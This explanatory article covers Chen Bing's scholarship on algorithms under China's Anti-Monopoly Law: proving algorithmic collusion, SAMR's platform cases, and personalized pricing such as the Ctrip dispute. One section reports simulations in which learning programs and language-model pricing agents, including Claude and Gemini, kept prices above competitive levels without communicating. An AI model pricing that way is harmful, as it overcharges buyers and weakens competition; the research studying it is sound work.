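# Chen Bing (陈兵) on algorithms, algorithmic collusion and competition enforcement in China

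## Who is Chen Bing, and what law does he want applied to algorithms?

Chen Bing (陈兵) is a Chinese legal scholar at Nankai University in Tianjin who writes on competition law and the digital economy. Much of his recent work deals with the algorithms that companies use to set prices, rank search results, recommend videos and assign deliveries to couriers. He asks how far the Anti-Monopoly Law, China's main competition statute, can address the harm these algorithms do to rivals and customers, and what regulators, courts and companies should do where it falls short.

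An algorithm of this kind turns data into decisions, often thousands of times a day, without anyone reviewing each case. A hotel site's pricing program reads bookings and rivals' rates and posts a new rate. A shopping platform's ranking program decides which seller a customer sees first, and a drop from the first page to the fifth can cost a seller more than any fee. A delivery app's dispatch program picks the courier and sets the time allowed. Competition lawyers worry that pricing programs might keep competitors' prices in step (algorithmic collusion) or charge a loyal customer more than a new one (popularly called big-data price discrimination in China). They also worry that a platform can use its ranking program to quietly punish sellers who also trade elsewhere.

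### Career and writings

Nankai University School of Law's staff profile *Chen Bing* (2021) lists him as a professor, director of the university's Competition Law Research Center and head of the law school's department of economic law, the branch of Chinese law that covers state regulation of markets. Chen was born in 1980, comes from Jingzhou in Hubei province and holds a doctorate in law. He supervised postgraduates at Jilin University both before and during his work at Nankai.

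His earlier articles deal mostly with unfair competition on the internet. In a 2019 article, he reviewed cases that courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong decided between 2000 and 2018, and reconsidered how much it should matter in an unfair competition suit whether the two firms compete. In 2020 he wrote twice with Zhao Qing about platforms that block each other's links. He discussed algorithmic collusion briefly in *数据要素市场高质量发展的竞争法治推进* (Chen and Zhao, 2021), an article on data markets that he wrote with Zhao Bingyuan, then a master's student, for the *Journal of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics*. At the time, they saw only early signs in China of the new data monopolies, including collusion.

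By 2024 algorithms had become central to Chen's work. Chen (2024) discusses algorithmic collusion in *数字经济下算法共谋风险及反垄断法规制进路*, published in *Legal Forum*, and the difficulty authorities have in identifying it, preserving evidence of it and deciding who is responsible. Chen and Dong Siyan (2024) write about regular supervision, meaning steady oversight in place of short campaigns, and about classifying algorithms by type and risk in *常态化监管与算法分类分级治理模式更新*, published in *Academic Forum*. In the same year Chen also published an article on data and unfair competition in *Intellectual Property*, another on data markets, and a long programmatic piece in the journal of the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law. *Standardizing Platform Recommendations*, a shorter essay by Chen available in English, uses an infringement suit between the video site iQIYI and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to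 show how hard it is to write rules for recommendation algorithms.

### What an authority must prove

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces the Anti-Monopoly Law, which took effect in 2008. The legislature revised it in June 2022, effective 1 August. Article 3 of the revised law (NPC Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国反垄断法*, 2022) lists three kinds of monopolistic conduct: monopoly agreements, abuse of a dominant market position, and mergers that restrict competition or may do so. Merger control concerns acquisitions, so a firm's use of algorithms falls under the rules on agreements or the rules on dominance, which require quite different proof.

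Article 16 defines a monopoly agreement as an agreement, decision or other concerted practice that excludes or restricts competition. Article 17 bars competitors from fixing prices, limiting output, dividing up markets, restricting new technology and jointly boycotting a trading partner, and SAMR can add to the list. The authority must show that the firms compete with one another, that they coordinated, and that the coordination is of a kind on the list. It need not show that any of them is large. Article 18 sets a looser rule for suppliers and their resellers, under which fixing a resale price is not banned if the firm proves that the arrangement does not restrict competition. Article 17 has no such defence, but Article 20 exempts some agreements that serve research, efficiency or the public interest. For most of those grounds, the firm must also prove that the agreement does not seriously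 restrict competition and that consumers share the gain. Under Article 19, a firm that organises other firms' agreement, or gives it substantial help, is also liable.

Coordination is the hard element to prove when software sets prices. Two sellers whose programs arrive at the same high price may never have communicated, and the statute does not ban equal prices as such.

The dominance route can apply to a firm acting alone, but the authority must first establish that the firm has a dominant market position. Article 22 defines this as the power to control prices, quantities or other terms in a market, or to keep others out. Article 23 lists the evidence: market share, control over sales channels, the firm's money and technology, how far others depend on it, and how easily newcomers can enter. Under Article 24, SAMR may presume dominance where one firm holds half the market, two together hold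 two thirds, or three together hold three quarters. The presumption doesn't cover any firm in such a group with less than a tenth of the market, and a firm it does cover can rebut it.

A firm does not break the law just by being large. The authority must also prove one of the abuses in Article 22, which include unfairly high prices, sales below cost, refusal to deal, exclusive dealing, tying, and different terms for trading partners in the same position. Except for unfair pricing, these are unlawful only if the firm has no legitimate reason for them. The penalties on both routes are broadly the same. The authority confiscates the illegal gains and fines the firm 1 to 10 percent of its previous year's sales. In especially serious cases, SAMR can multiply the fine by two to five under Article 63.

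Any dominance case depends on how the market is defined, and Chen and Zhao regard this as the first obstacle to applying the statute to data businesses. The usual test imagines a single seller of a product raising its price slightly, and asks whether enough customers would leave to make the increase unprofitable. If they would, the market is wider than that product. The test requires a price, but raw data often has no identifiable one. Chen and Zhao propose dividing the business into stages and varying something measurable at each. For collecting, storing and cleaning data, they would test an increase in cost. Where a firm uses data to produce a service, they would suppose that its algorithms became slower, less productive or less accurate, and ask where customers would turn.

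The proposal is workable on paper, but Chen and Zhao do not specify how much worse the algorithm must get before the answer counts, and the width of the market depends on that figure. They also suggest judging the harm to competition by a firm's strength at each stage, because the better it collects and processes data, the greater the effect of its conduct. This seems to confuse technical strength, which is evidence of dominance under Article 23, with whether a strong firm has done anything wrong, which the statute treats separately under Article 22. Under their approach, an innovative company with excellent algorithms would be judged more harmful to competition even if it had harmed nobody.

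### What Articles 9 and 22 add

The 2022 revision added algorithms to the statute in two places. Article 9, in the general provisions, bars firms from using data and algorithms, technology, capital advantages or platform rules to engage in monopolistic conduct that the law prohibits. A new paragraph in Article 22 bars dominant firms from using data, algorithms, technology or platform rules to commit the abuses the article lists.

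Both clauses refer to prohibitions elsewhere in the statute. An authority that relies on Article 9 still has to prove every element of an agreement or an abuse, with the algorithm as the means of carrying it out. The clauses do remove the possible defence that a program, rather than a person, carried out the conduct, and they identify algorithms as something for investigators to examine.

In *Antitrust Regulation Insight*, a 2022 article in English, Chen and his research assistant Fu Xiaou welcome Article 9 as a direct answer to the problems of the platform economy and praise the legislature for naming specific practices. However, they misquote Article 22 as making it an abuse for a dominant firm to use algorithms and platform rules to set up barriers and impose unreasonable restrictions on others. That wording resembles the October 2021 draft and does not appear in the enacted paragraph.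 The draft would have made an unreasonable restriction by algorithm an abuse in its own right, whereas under the law in force SAMR has to fit the conduct into one of the listed kinds of abuse or use its power to recognise a new one.

### The Algorithm Recommendation Provisions

Besides the statute, a set of rules governs the algorithms themselves, regardless of the size of the firm using them. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), or Algorithm Recommendation Provisions, took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses "algorithm recommendation technology" to provide internet information services within China. The term covers programs that generate content, push personalised items, rank and select, filter searches, and dispatch or schedule, so it includes a courier app's assignment of orders.

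The Cyberspace Administration (the national internet regulator), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and SAMR issued the Provisions jointly. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates, and the others act within their own fields. An earlier draft had left administration to the Cyberspace Administration, as Toner, Creemers and Webster note in *Translation* (2022), their English translation of the rules. SAMR's addition matters here because the Provisions touch on competition. JURIST's *China creates new rules to control algorithm recommendation services* (2022), a legal news report, lists monopoly and unfair competition among the forbidden uses, along with manipulating public opinion and evading supervision. But the Provisions do not define monopoly, so an official who wants to apply that ban has to rely on the Anti-Monopoly Law and its two routes.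 The Provisions do add duties that apply without proof of market power, such as protections for minors and the elderly and, for some services, filing algorithms with the authorities.

### The platform campaign of 2020 to 2022

These texts date from a period when SAMR went from leaving internet companies almost alone to fining them heavily. Chen and Fu date the change to late 2020. On 14 December SAMR imposed the maximum fine in three cases of unreported acquisitions, including one by Alibaba. These were the first such fines in the digital economy. Antitrust guidelines for platforms followed in February 2021. On 10 April SAMR penalised Alibaba for forcing merchants to "choose one of two", meaning they could sell on its platforms or a rival's but not both. In July it prohibited the merger of Huya and Douyu, two video game streaming sites in which Tencent held stakes, after rejecting the conditions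 Tencent had offered. In October it penalised the food delivery company Meituan for exclusive dealing.

Alibaba paid a fine of 18.228 billion yuan and Meituan one of 3.442 billion, according to *互联网反垄断与投资影响报告（2021）*, a report on the year's internet cases by Wang, Zhang and Sun (2022). The fines came to 4 and 3 percent of the companies' annual sales in China, well inside the statutory range. SAMR found that Alibaba had used platform rules, data and algorithms to enforce exclusivity, for instance by moving disobedient merchants down the search results. The offence was still ordinary exclusive dealing, and SAMR proved it under the old text of the law, before Articles 9 and 22 mentioned algorithms.

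Chen and Fu report 176 monopoly cases, 23.586 billion yuan in fines and 727 merger reviews for 2021, with one merger prohibited and four approved with conditions. The totals match those SAMR announced in March 2022, as Cheng reported in *China's anti-monopoly efforts bear fruit* (2022). Chen and Fu mistakenly attribute the merger reviews to "the court system", but SAMR conducted them. SAMR's later annual report, as summarized by China Justice Observer, lists 175 cases: 11 monopoly agreements, 11 abuses of dominance, 107 unlawful mergers and 46 abuses of power by government bodies.

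The campaign looks less sweeping when the total is broken down. More than half the cases concerned mergers that companies had failed to report, and over 80 of those involved platform companies, according to *Antitrust in China* (2022), a review by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The maximum fine for failing to report a merger was then 500,000 yuan. Tencent paid that amount over its purchase of China Music Corporation, although SAMR also ordered it to restore competition in online music. Two decisions, against Alibaba and Meituan, accounted for 92 percent of the year's fines, as Li notes in *Alibaba, Meituan paid the bulk of China's US$3 billion antitrust fines*. So the campaign established that SAMR would act against the largest platforms over exclusive dealing, but it gave companies little guidance on pricing algorithms.

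### Chen's position on enforcement

Chen and Fu support the campaign and call its results remarkable, but they warn against carrying it too far. They object to reading the central leadership's phrase "strengthening antitrust" as a call to pursue platforms, or as a matter for enforcement agencies alone. In their view, antitrust also includes private lawsuits and companies' own compliance. They consider platform regulation wider than antitrust, since it also covers personal data, consumer protection and the rules of particular industries such as ride-hailing. They argue that development and regulation should carry equal weight, and that agencies should not sacrifice long-term growth for short-term results.

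Chen and Fu want regulators to put guidance before punishment by explaining policy, consulting and meeting with companies before any violation occurs. Once a case begins, they want regulators to follow the law strictly, with public rules for opening the case, investigating, holding hearings and disclosing the result. The statute already supports part of this. Article 55 lets the authority summon a company's managers and ask for improvements, and Article 53 lets it suspend an investigation if the company commits to undo the effects of its conduct. Chen and Fu would go further than the law on disclosure, because Article 52 says the authority may publish its decisions in conduct cases but does not require it to. They also want digital tools that link regulators and platforms for real-time supervision, while fully respecting the platforms' independence in running their business. These two aims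 are in tension, and the article does not specify how much a regulator may monitor.

Two years later, Chen (2024), in the Shanghai article *我国数字经济高质量发展的法治维度及展开*, set out a program that applied the same outlook to regulation, legislation, courts and compliance. Chen wants regulators to grade their supervision by type and risk. The government should lead on compliance, with companies, trade associations and consumers taking part, and firms that manage their own legal risks should receive incentives. Courts should be cautious about digital practices whose effects nobody can yet judge, and should take a dynamic view of competition. In economics, that means considering entry and innovation over time rather than today's prices and market shares. Chen (2024), in *规制数据不正当竞争行为的司法实践检视及改进方向*, an article on data disputes, likewise recommends deciding case by case.

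These principles are hard to dispute, but they do not settle a concrete case. Suppose a dominant delivery platform's ranking program demotes restaurants that also list with a new competitor. Giving equal weight to development and regulation favours neither side. A dynamic view might excuse the platform, because newcomers with better technology could soon displace it, or condemn it, because the demotion keeps those newcomers out. The outcome depends on Article 22, under which the issues are whether the platform is dominant, whether the demotion amounts to exclusive dealing, and whether the platform has a legitimate reason for it. Chen and Zhao had themselves complained in 2021 that judges in data disputes lacked definite criteria and so fell back on a general clause and on "business ethics". They offered four criteria for deciding when one firm unlawfully obstructs another's access to data: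 intent, damage to competition, damage to innovation, and harm to consumers. A judge could hear evidence on each, but Chen and Zhao do not rank them, so the court would have to decide how to weigh them if a practice helped consumers today while slowing a rival's innovation.

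## When do pricing algorithms make competitors guilty of collusion?

Algorithmic collusion (算法共谋) is any coordination between competitors that software carries out, assists or produces. In his 2024 article in *Legal Forum*, Chen describes it as better hidden and easier to bring about than older kinds of monopolistic conduct. An example with invented figures helps show where the three difficulties he describes arise: identification, evidence and responsibility.

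### How software helps two sellers hold a high price

Two online shops sell similar desk lamps, which cost them 80 yuan apiece. When they compete, both charge 110 yuan, and each sells 90 lamps a day for a profit of 2,700 yuan. If they set the price together, they would choose 140 yuan. Each would then sell only 60 lamps but earn 3,600 yuan.

Either shop can earn more by undercutting the 140 yuan price. If one drops to 120 yuan while the other stays at 140, it sells 120 lamps a day and earns 4,800 yuan. If the rival takes 30 days to notice, the first shop gains an extra 36,000 yuan, and 40 days with the price back at 110 yuan would wipe that out. If the rival's software detects the cut within an hour, the shop gains only 50 yuan and loses it again in 80 minutes. The shops then have little reason to undercut each other, so the high price holds.

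Xu Lei (2025), in *算法合谋、“协议”界定与司法实践*, a policy brief from Liaoning University, identifies three ways in which algorithms help firms collude: quick detection, more frequent price changes, and leaving pricing to an outside service that rivals also use. Huang Yongzhen (2023), in *数字经济时代算法共谋的反垄断法规制*, adds that algorithms make collusion possible in less concentrated markets, where it used to break down.

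### What would prove an agreement at 140 yuan?

Equal prices alone do not prove collusion, so without a written or oral agreement, an authority has to show a concerted practice. SAMR (2023) defines a concerted practice in its regulation on monopoly agreements (*禁止垄断协议规定*) as coordination in substance without an explicit agreement. Under Article 6, officials must consider whether the firms acted alike, whether they communicated their intentions or exchanged information, whether they can reasonably explain acting alike, and the market's structure and recent changes.

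That list includes communication as a factor but doesn't expressly require it. Article 13, on algorithms, likewise lists coordinated conduct beside communication and the exchange of sensitive information as a way for competitors to reach an agreement. An official could therefore argue that firms engaged in a concerted practice without ever communicating. That would be a bold case, though, because an authority needs preliminary evidence of an agreement even to open an investigation, and competition also makes prices converge.

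How hard it is to prove collusion depends on how the shops reached 140 yuan. Su Xinjian and Shen Yunfeng (2024), in *算法共谋主观联系标准构建*, divide algorithmic collusion into four forms: messenger, hub-and-spoke, predictable agent and digital eye. Yang (2025), in *The Algorithmic Collusion Dilemma in the Framework of Anti-Monopoly Law*, divides it in much the same way and counts the messenger and hub-and-spoke forms as express collusion. The other two are tacit, meaning firms coordinate without explicit communication.

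In the messenger form, the managers of the two shops meet, agree on 140 yuan and have it coded into their pricing programs, which only carry out the decision. Article 8 of SAMR's regulation bans competitors from agreeing on a price or on a formula or algorithm for calculating one. The agreement is proved in the same way as any other cartel. In a 2023 penalty decision, the Anhui Administration for Market Regulation found that four people from two bottled-gas companies in Bengbu had met in an office in January 2018 and orally agreed on 70 yuan for a small bottle, 105 for a medium one and 350 for a large one. Both companies sent price notices to their outlets on 30 January. If they had used a software update instead of notices, the case would have been much the same, and perhaps easier to prove if the system had logged who entered the prices and when.

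Authorities can also hope that one of the firms will confess. Under SAMR's regulation, the first to report an agreement and hand over important evidence can escape punishment or have the penalty reduced by at least 80 percent. The second can get a reduction of 30 to 50 percent. Managers also have a reason to come forward, since those personally responsible face fines of up to 1 million yuan.

In hub-and-spoke collusion, competitors can coordinate without meeting, as when both shops subscribe to the same supplier's pricing tool, which recommends 140 yuan to each. Article 19 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, added in 2022, can also apply to the supplier, and SAMR's regulation defines organizing an agreement and substantially helping it. An organizer either plays a decisive or leading part in determining who joins and on what terms, or signs contracts with several competing customers who then communicate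 or exchange information through it. Substantial help includes providing necessary support and creating conditions that are key to making the agreement work.

There must still be an agreement for the supplier to organize or assist. Investigators would want to know whether the tool used one shop's unpublished sales or planned prices to advise the other, whether the supplier told each shop that its rival had signed up, and how often the shops overrode the tool's recommendations. If each shop bought the tool for its own reasons and the tool read only public prices, the case is weak. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a suit against Las Vegas hotels and their software provider, an American appeal court similarly held that firms do not fix prices unlawfully merely by independently adopting the same kind of pricing software (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

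The shops could also reach 140 yuan without a common supplier. Suppose each writes its own program, which matches the rival's price at once and tries one yuan more every morning, going back down if the rival has not followed by noon. Starting from 110 yuan, the price climbs to 140 in 30 days. It stops there because both shops would earn slightly less at 141 yuan. Neither has a reason to cut its price, because if one drops to 120 yuan and the other follows immediately, each earns 3,200 yuan a day instead of 3,600. This is the predictable agent form, in which each seller relies on the other's program to react in a known way.

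An authority could show that these shops acted alike, but each could reply that matching a competitor is ordinary retail practice. To prove an agreement, the authority would need some evidence that the shops meant their rules for each other as well as for customers. A message describing the rule would be enough. It might also be enough if a shop regularly posted high prices at three in the morning, when hardly anyone is shopping, and withdrew them if the other shop did not respond.

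In the digital eye form, each shop installs a program that learns by trial and error which prices earn the most, and after some months both charge 140 yuan. Nobody chose that price, and perhaps nobody expected it. The managers' emails may contain no evidence of an agreement, and the code may contain only an instruction to maximize profit. All three of Chen's difficulties arise here. It is hard to see what an authority could call an agreement unless the managers knew what the programs would do, for example because a developer had shown them that profits rise once the rival installs the product too. It is also unclear whether the shops or the developers should be held responsible.

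### Do learning programs really collude?

Much of the concern about the digital eye form goes back to simulations that Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published in 2020. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price and updates the estimate as results come in. Two such programs sold competing products in a simulated market and had no way to communicate. Prices settled above the competitive level (Lee 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*). The programs also punished a price cut, then returned to the high price. The punishment suggests collusion, because two programs that were simply bad at pricing would not be expected to punish price cuts.

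Later researchers disputed this reading. According to Lee, some found that programs can end up with high prices because they stopped experimenting too early, and others found that the result depends on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at prices it did not charge. The strongest recent evidence against a general tendency to collude comes from Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. They paired seven standard learning methods in every combination, in a market where all buyers choose the cheaper of two identical products, and ran each pairing for 10 million periods. Of the 21 pairings that did not involve a method called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. So did five of the seven pairings with UCB, but two UCB programs facing each other stayed near the maximum price. *Algorithmic collusion and the minimum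 price Markov game* also reports that tacit coordination generally does not arise on its own in markets where the lowest bid wins, such as public auctions.

Sara Fish and colleagues put agents built on the language model GPT-4 into Calvano's market for 300 periods and told them to maximize long-run profit. The agents soon charged above-competitive prices without communicating, although small changes in the wording of the instruction affected how high the prices went.

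Lee extended the test to four sellers and four models, each the cheapest from its provider, and ran each mix of models 20 times for 200 periods. Lee measures collusion on a scale from 0 percent, the competitive profit, to 100 percent, the profit of a joint monopoly. For the lamp shops, these would be 2,700 yuan and 3,600 yuan. Markets in which all four sellers used Claude reached 79 percent, Gemini markets 72 percent and DeepSeek markets 24 percent. Sellers in GPT markets earned no more than the competitive profit, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. In mixed markets, Gemini raised the price most but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less. A rule that applied to whichever firm led the price increase could therefore miss the firms that profited most.

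Bichler and colleagues found that the way a seller sets up its model also affects prices. Agents that saw rivals' past prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high, while those that saw only summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing at intervals moved towards competition when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and warn that auditing the model and its instructions is not enough.

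Evidence from real markets supports the more worrying simulations. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Still, high prices do not prove coordination. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) traces them to sellers that estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the price that would be best if the model were right. An authority that found the lamp shops charging 140 yuan would have to rule out that kind of mistake too.

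### Chen's remedies and his colleagues' answers

Chen starts from the aims of the Anti-Monopoly Law, which include encouraging innovation and economic efficiency as well as preventing monopoly. He wants better rules to support the law, attention to whether platforms' own rules are reasonable, and better technology and staff for regulators. The article's keywords include a right to have algorithms explained (算法解释权).

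Technology and staff would help most with evidence, because someone has to be able to read a pricing program and rerun it on old data. Examining platform rules would help in hub-and-spoke cases, where a rule itself may be the means of coordination. A right to an explanation might uncover a shared formula or a rival's data in the system, but an accurate explanation of a learning program's price could be just that 140 yuan earned the most. These measures don't settle whether what two such programs do counts as an agreement, which Chen leaves to the supporting rules.

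Some of his colleagues are more definite. Zhao Xiaomeng (2024), in *算法默示合谋反垄断规制理念的反思与回正*, would keep the current definition of a monopoly agreement. Zhao places tacit collusion between independent conduct and an agreement, and considers its economic result legally neutral. Zhao therefore thinks the authority should intervene only if there are "plus factors", or further facts that point to coordination. Zhao also argues that algorithms make tacit collusion easier but do not change how it works or necessarily cause a new kind of harm.

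This clearly answers Chen's first difficulty, identification. The lamp shops with matching rules or learning programs would break no law unless investigators found something more than the price. But the answer offers little on evidence or responsibility, and buyers would still be paying 30 yuan extra. The claim that software changes nothing essential is also open to doubt. Although the mechanism may be the same, a cartel that used to collapse because cheating took a month to detect might now last for years.

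Gao Jiancheng (2024), in *算法共谋的反垄断法规制挑战与对策*, would reserve the rules on monopoly agreements for firms that communicated and clearly agreed. Where an authority cannot show this, Gao would turn to collective dominance (共同市场支配地位), under which the authority treats several firms as one dominant firm. This too mainly addresses the problem of identification, since the authority does not have to find a message between the shops. Gao also proposes better ways to discover violations, which is relevant to evidence.

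But the authority would still have to prove an abuse, most likely an unfairly high price. In the example we know that competition would have produced 110 yuan. A real investigator would have to estimate that figure and then say how far above it a price becomes unfair. Nor does collective dominance dispose of intent. Jiao Haitao and Song Tingting (2021), in *数字时代共同市场支配地位的认定标准*, complain that the statute has no special test for it and that Chinese authorities have applied it too simply. They propose four requirements:

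- market conditions or economic links that favour lasting parallel conduct;
- behaviour so uniform that outsiders face the firms as a single body;
- a shared awareness that the conduct is anticompetitive;
- no effective check from competitors, trading partners or consumers.

If two shops' programs learned on their own to charge 140 yuan, the shops would probably not meet the requirement of shared awareness, yet this is exactly the case Gao needs the doctrine to cover.

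A third proposal, from Fang Dianhui's *算法时代垄断协同行为认定理论的完善* in Beihang University's social science journal, would change the burden of proof. If a firm knows or can foresee its rivals' relevant information, Fang would presume an exchange of information unless the firm produces evidence to the contrary. Fang would also have investigators look for "artificial" features in how firms design and run their algorithms, especially settings that make prices more transparent or programs more alike. This addresses both identification and evidence, and it also helps with responsibility because someone chose those settings.

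The presumption seems too broad if "relevant information" includes public prices, which every online shop can see. The search for artificial features is more promising. It would make Zhao Xiaomeng's "plus factors" more specific, and it fits the finding of Bichler and colleagues that prices depend on what data a seller gives its program and how often the program acts.

Huang deals most directly with responsibility. Huang would hold the designer of an algorithm liable if at fault, and would not accept the neutrality of technology as a defence. A firm using the algorithm would be to blame if it took no active steps to prevent collusion and collusion followed. Huang would also treat some cases of presumed knowledge and presumed consent as communication between the firms. The lamp shops could then be liable for what their programs learned, provided a court could say what a careful shop would have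 done. A careful shop might, for instance, have tested the program against a copy of itself before using it.

### SAMR's guidance and cases

SAMR has since provided some of what Chen asked for. In February 2026 it issued antitrust compliance guidelines for internet platforms, which list algorithmic collusion as one of eight high-risk practices (Caixin, *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices*, 2026). Article 6 (SAMR, *互联网平台反垄断合规指引*, 2026) warns competing platforms not to communicate through shared data pools, cloud storage or artificial intelligence, not to exchange pricing models or commission rates, and not to use algorithms to coordinate dynamic pricing or rankings.

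The article's example is disappointing because it assumes collusion, which is the hard part to prove. In it, two competing platforms "collude through algorithms" to unify their pricing mechanisms and commission rates, and so reach a monopoly agreement. This covers managers who agree and then use software, but it doesn't help with programs that reach the same price by themselves. The guidance on shared intermediaries is more useful. In the example under Article 8, a platform signs similar price agreements with competing merchants and thereby gets them to exchange sensitive information.

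The guidelines also suggest that platforms review all their rules, much as Chen wanted regulators to do, and screen their pricing algorithms for uniform price recommendations and strategic sharing of algorithms. They encourage platforms to make the algorithms' logic explainable and keep full audit records. Such records would be valuable evidence, but the guidelines are not mandatory under Article 37, so a firm that wants to hide its conduct can ignore them.

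No SAMR penalty for algorithmic collusion is publicly known as of early December 2026. SAMR's algorithm cases concern single firms. In the first half of 2026, for example, it supervised the freight platform Huolala as the company stopped using algorithms to push down haulage rates, according to National Business Daily (2026).

The largest of these cases does show that evidence is less difficult to gather than it seemed in 2024. On 25 July 2026 SAMR ordered the travel site Trip.com to pay about 5.2 billion yuan in fines and confiscated income for abusing its dominance over hotels. *代价高昂的“携程之旅”* (Slaughter and May, 2026) reports that officials examined algorithm code and technical documents, consulted outside experts and analysed more than 10,000 gigabytes of data in about six months. In a collusion case, they would need similar access to at least two companies and would have to work out how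 the companies' programs affected each other.

On 2 December Wang Shizhong, head of SAMR's competition coordination department, set out its plans for the five years to 2030. They resemble Chen's list: more supporting rules, more training for officials, and tools based on large AI models to watch for monopolistic conduct. China News Service (2026) reported that Wang listed algorithmic collusion among the new kinds of conduct that SAMR still needs to research further.

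## When is it unlawful to charge customers different prices?

A firm can practise personalized pricing on its own. It collects data about its customers, sorts them into groups, estimates how sensitive each group is to price, and charges accordingly. In *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换*, Wang Xiaoye (2026), a competition scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, distinguishes this from dynamic pricing, such as an air fare that rises for everyone as the plane fills up. A seller knows much more about its regular customers than about new ones, so the regulars are most at risk of paying more. This is why the practice is popularly called 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece the people you know".

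Chen came to the subject late. Chen and Zhao mention price discrimination once in their 2021 article, as a tactic that large platforms use against companies that threaten them, and say nothing about overcharged consumers. In 2025 Chen published an article on regulating big-data price discrimination in the magazine *People's Tribune*. Wang cites this article among studies of the consumer's right to fair dealing.

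In *人工智能场景下消费者保护理路反思与重构*, which bears on the question indirectly, Chen (2019) argues that consumers are becoming less weak because they can now look up products, track deliveries and influence what firms make. He wants the law to stop assuming that consumers are naturally weak and to balance their interests with those of businesses. He worries about customers who abuse the seven-day right of return or post malicious reviews.

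This premise fits personalized pricing badly. A customer who can track a parcel may still not know what the site charged other customers for the same product. Meanwhile, the seller estimates the most the customer will pay, using the same data that Chen counts as a source of consumer power. He acknowledges, however, that shops and consumers are both weak compared with the platform that connects them.

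### Who pays more and who pays less

Jiao Haitao (2025), of China University of Political Science and Law, gives an example in *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径*. Five buyers would pay at most 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 yuan for the same product. The seller can charge everyone 8 yuan, or charge each buyer half a yuan less than that buyer's limit. Jiao leaves out the seller's costs, but if each unit costs 5 yuan to supply, 8 yuan is the most profitable single price. The buyers then fare as follows (in yuan).

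| Buyer | Limit | Gain at a single price of 8 | Personalized price | Gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 7 | does not buy | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 6 | does not buy | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Personalized pricing raises the seller's profit from 9 yuan to 12.5. D and E can now afford the product, while A and B lose 2 yuan between them. The buyers' combined gain falls from 3 yuan to 2.5, but with two more buyers like E it would rise to 3.5. Whether consumers gain overall therefore depends on how many people can't afford the single price, which an authority would have to find out market by market.

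Nobody seems to know how common the practice is. Britain's competition authority told an OECD meeting in 2018 that only 6 percent of prices in the markets it had checked varied between customers, by less than 1.6 percent on average. But Wang points out that the check was small and looked at a single customer characteristic. *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu, 2024) cites a Beijing consumer association survey in which eight in ten respondents thought they had been victims. The survey measures suspicion, because a personalized price looks just like a dynamic one to customers. Sellers can also disguise the practice. Jiao notes that a firm may show everyone the same list price and vary the discount, or show some customers the expensive products first.

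### The Ctrip customer

In July 2020 a customer surnamed Hu booked a hotel room for 2,889 yuan on Ctrip, Trip.com's Chinese booking site. She had "diamond" status, which was supposed to get her discounts. At the hotel she learned that the room cost 1,377.63 yuan. A court in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province, ruled in 2021 that Ctrip had defrauded her. It awarded her 4,777.48 yuan, which was three times the 1,511.37 yuan difference plus 243.37 yuan that Ctrip had not refunded.

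Like much of the public, HKU Business School's *The Dark Side of Algorithms* presents the case as price discrimination. The legal ground was the narrower one of fraud, which did not require Hu to prove that a program had used her data to raise the price. Wen and Zhu discuss a Shaoxing appeal judgment from the same year, apparently in this dispute, in which the court treated the price as fraudulent because it was far above the market price. They complain that courts in such cases consider whether the price was reasonable but not whether the seller's conduct meets the definition of fraud.

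That approach helps someone who paid double but does little for the more typical victim, who, according to Wen and Zhu, loses a few yuan. The evidence also compared Ctrip's price only with the hotel's, so it did not show what Ctrip charged other customers, which would matter under other laws.

### Why the Anti-Monopoly Law is the hardest to use

Article 22 of the Anti-Monopoly Law bars a dominant firm from treating trading partners in the same position differently without a legitimate reason. If Hu had sued under it, she would first have had to define a market, perhaps online hotel booking, and prove that Ctrip dominated it. Few people would pay for that evidence to recover 1,500 yuan.

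She would then need to point to another Ctrip customer who paid less for the same room on the same terms. SAMR's 2023 regulation on abuse of dominance would help her here because, under the passage Jiao quotes, customers can be in the same position even if their transaction data, preferences and spending habits differ. Ctrip could not defend the price by saying that diamond members book more often or care less about cost. It could still offer a reason unrelated to her, such as having bought the room from a more expensive supplier.

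Scholars also disagree about whether a tourist is a "trading partner". Lei Xi argues that the term means businesses in the rules on agreements between suppliers and resellers, and should mean the same here. Xu Guangyao argues that price discrimination is unlawful only if it harms competition, which overcharging a tourist usually doesn't. Both arguments draw partly on European law, where the ban covers discrimination that puts a trading partner at a "competitive disadvantage". Jiao replies that the Chinese text contains no such phrase and can cover consumers. Jiao seems to be right about the wording.

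A passenger surnamed Li brought such a claim against the ride-hailing company Didi and lost in the Supreme People's Court in November 2024. According to Jiao, the court found that Li had not proved dominance and that the alleged difference in treatment was not substantial. It added that Li might still have a claim under consumer or e-commerce law.

Jiao prefers to treat the worst cases as unfairly high pricing, another abuse under Article 22. Hu's evidence would fit that claim better, because the hotel's own price is a natural benchmark. This approach would also preserve the low prices for buyers like D and E. To decide when a price is excessive, Jiao would estimate the single price the firm would otherwise have charged, then let the firm recover what it gives up by selling to some customers for less.

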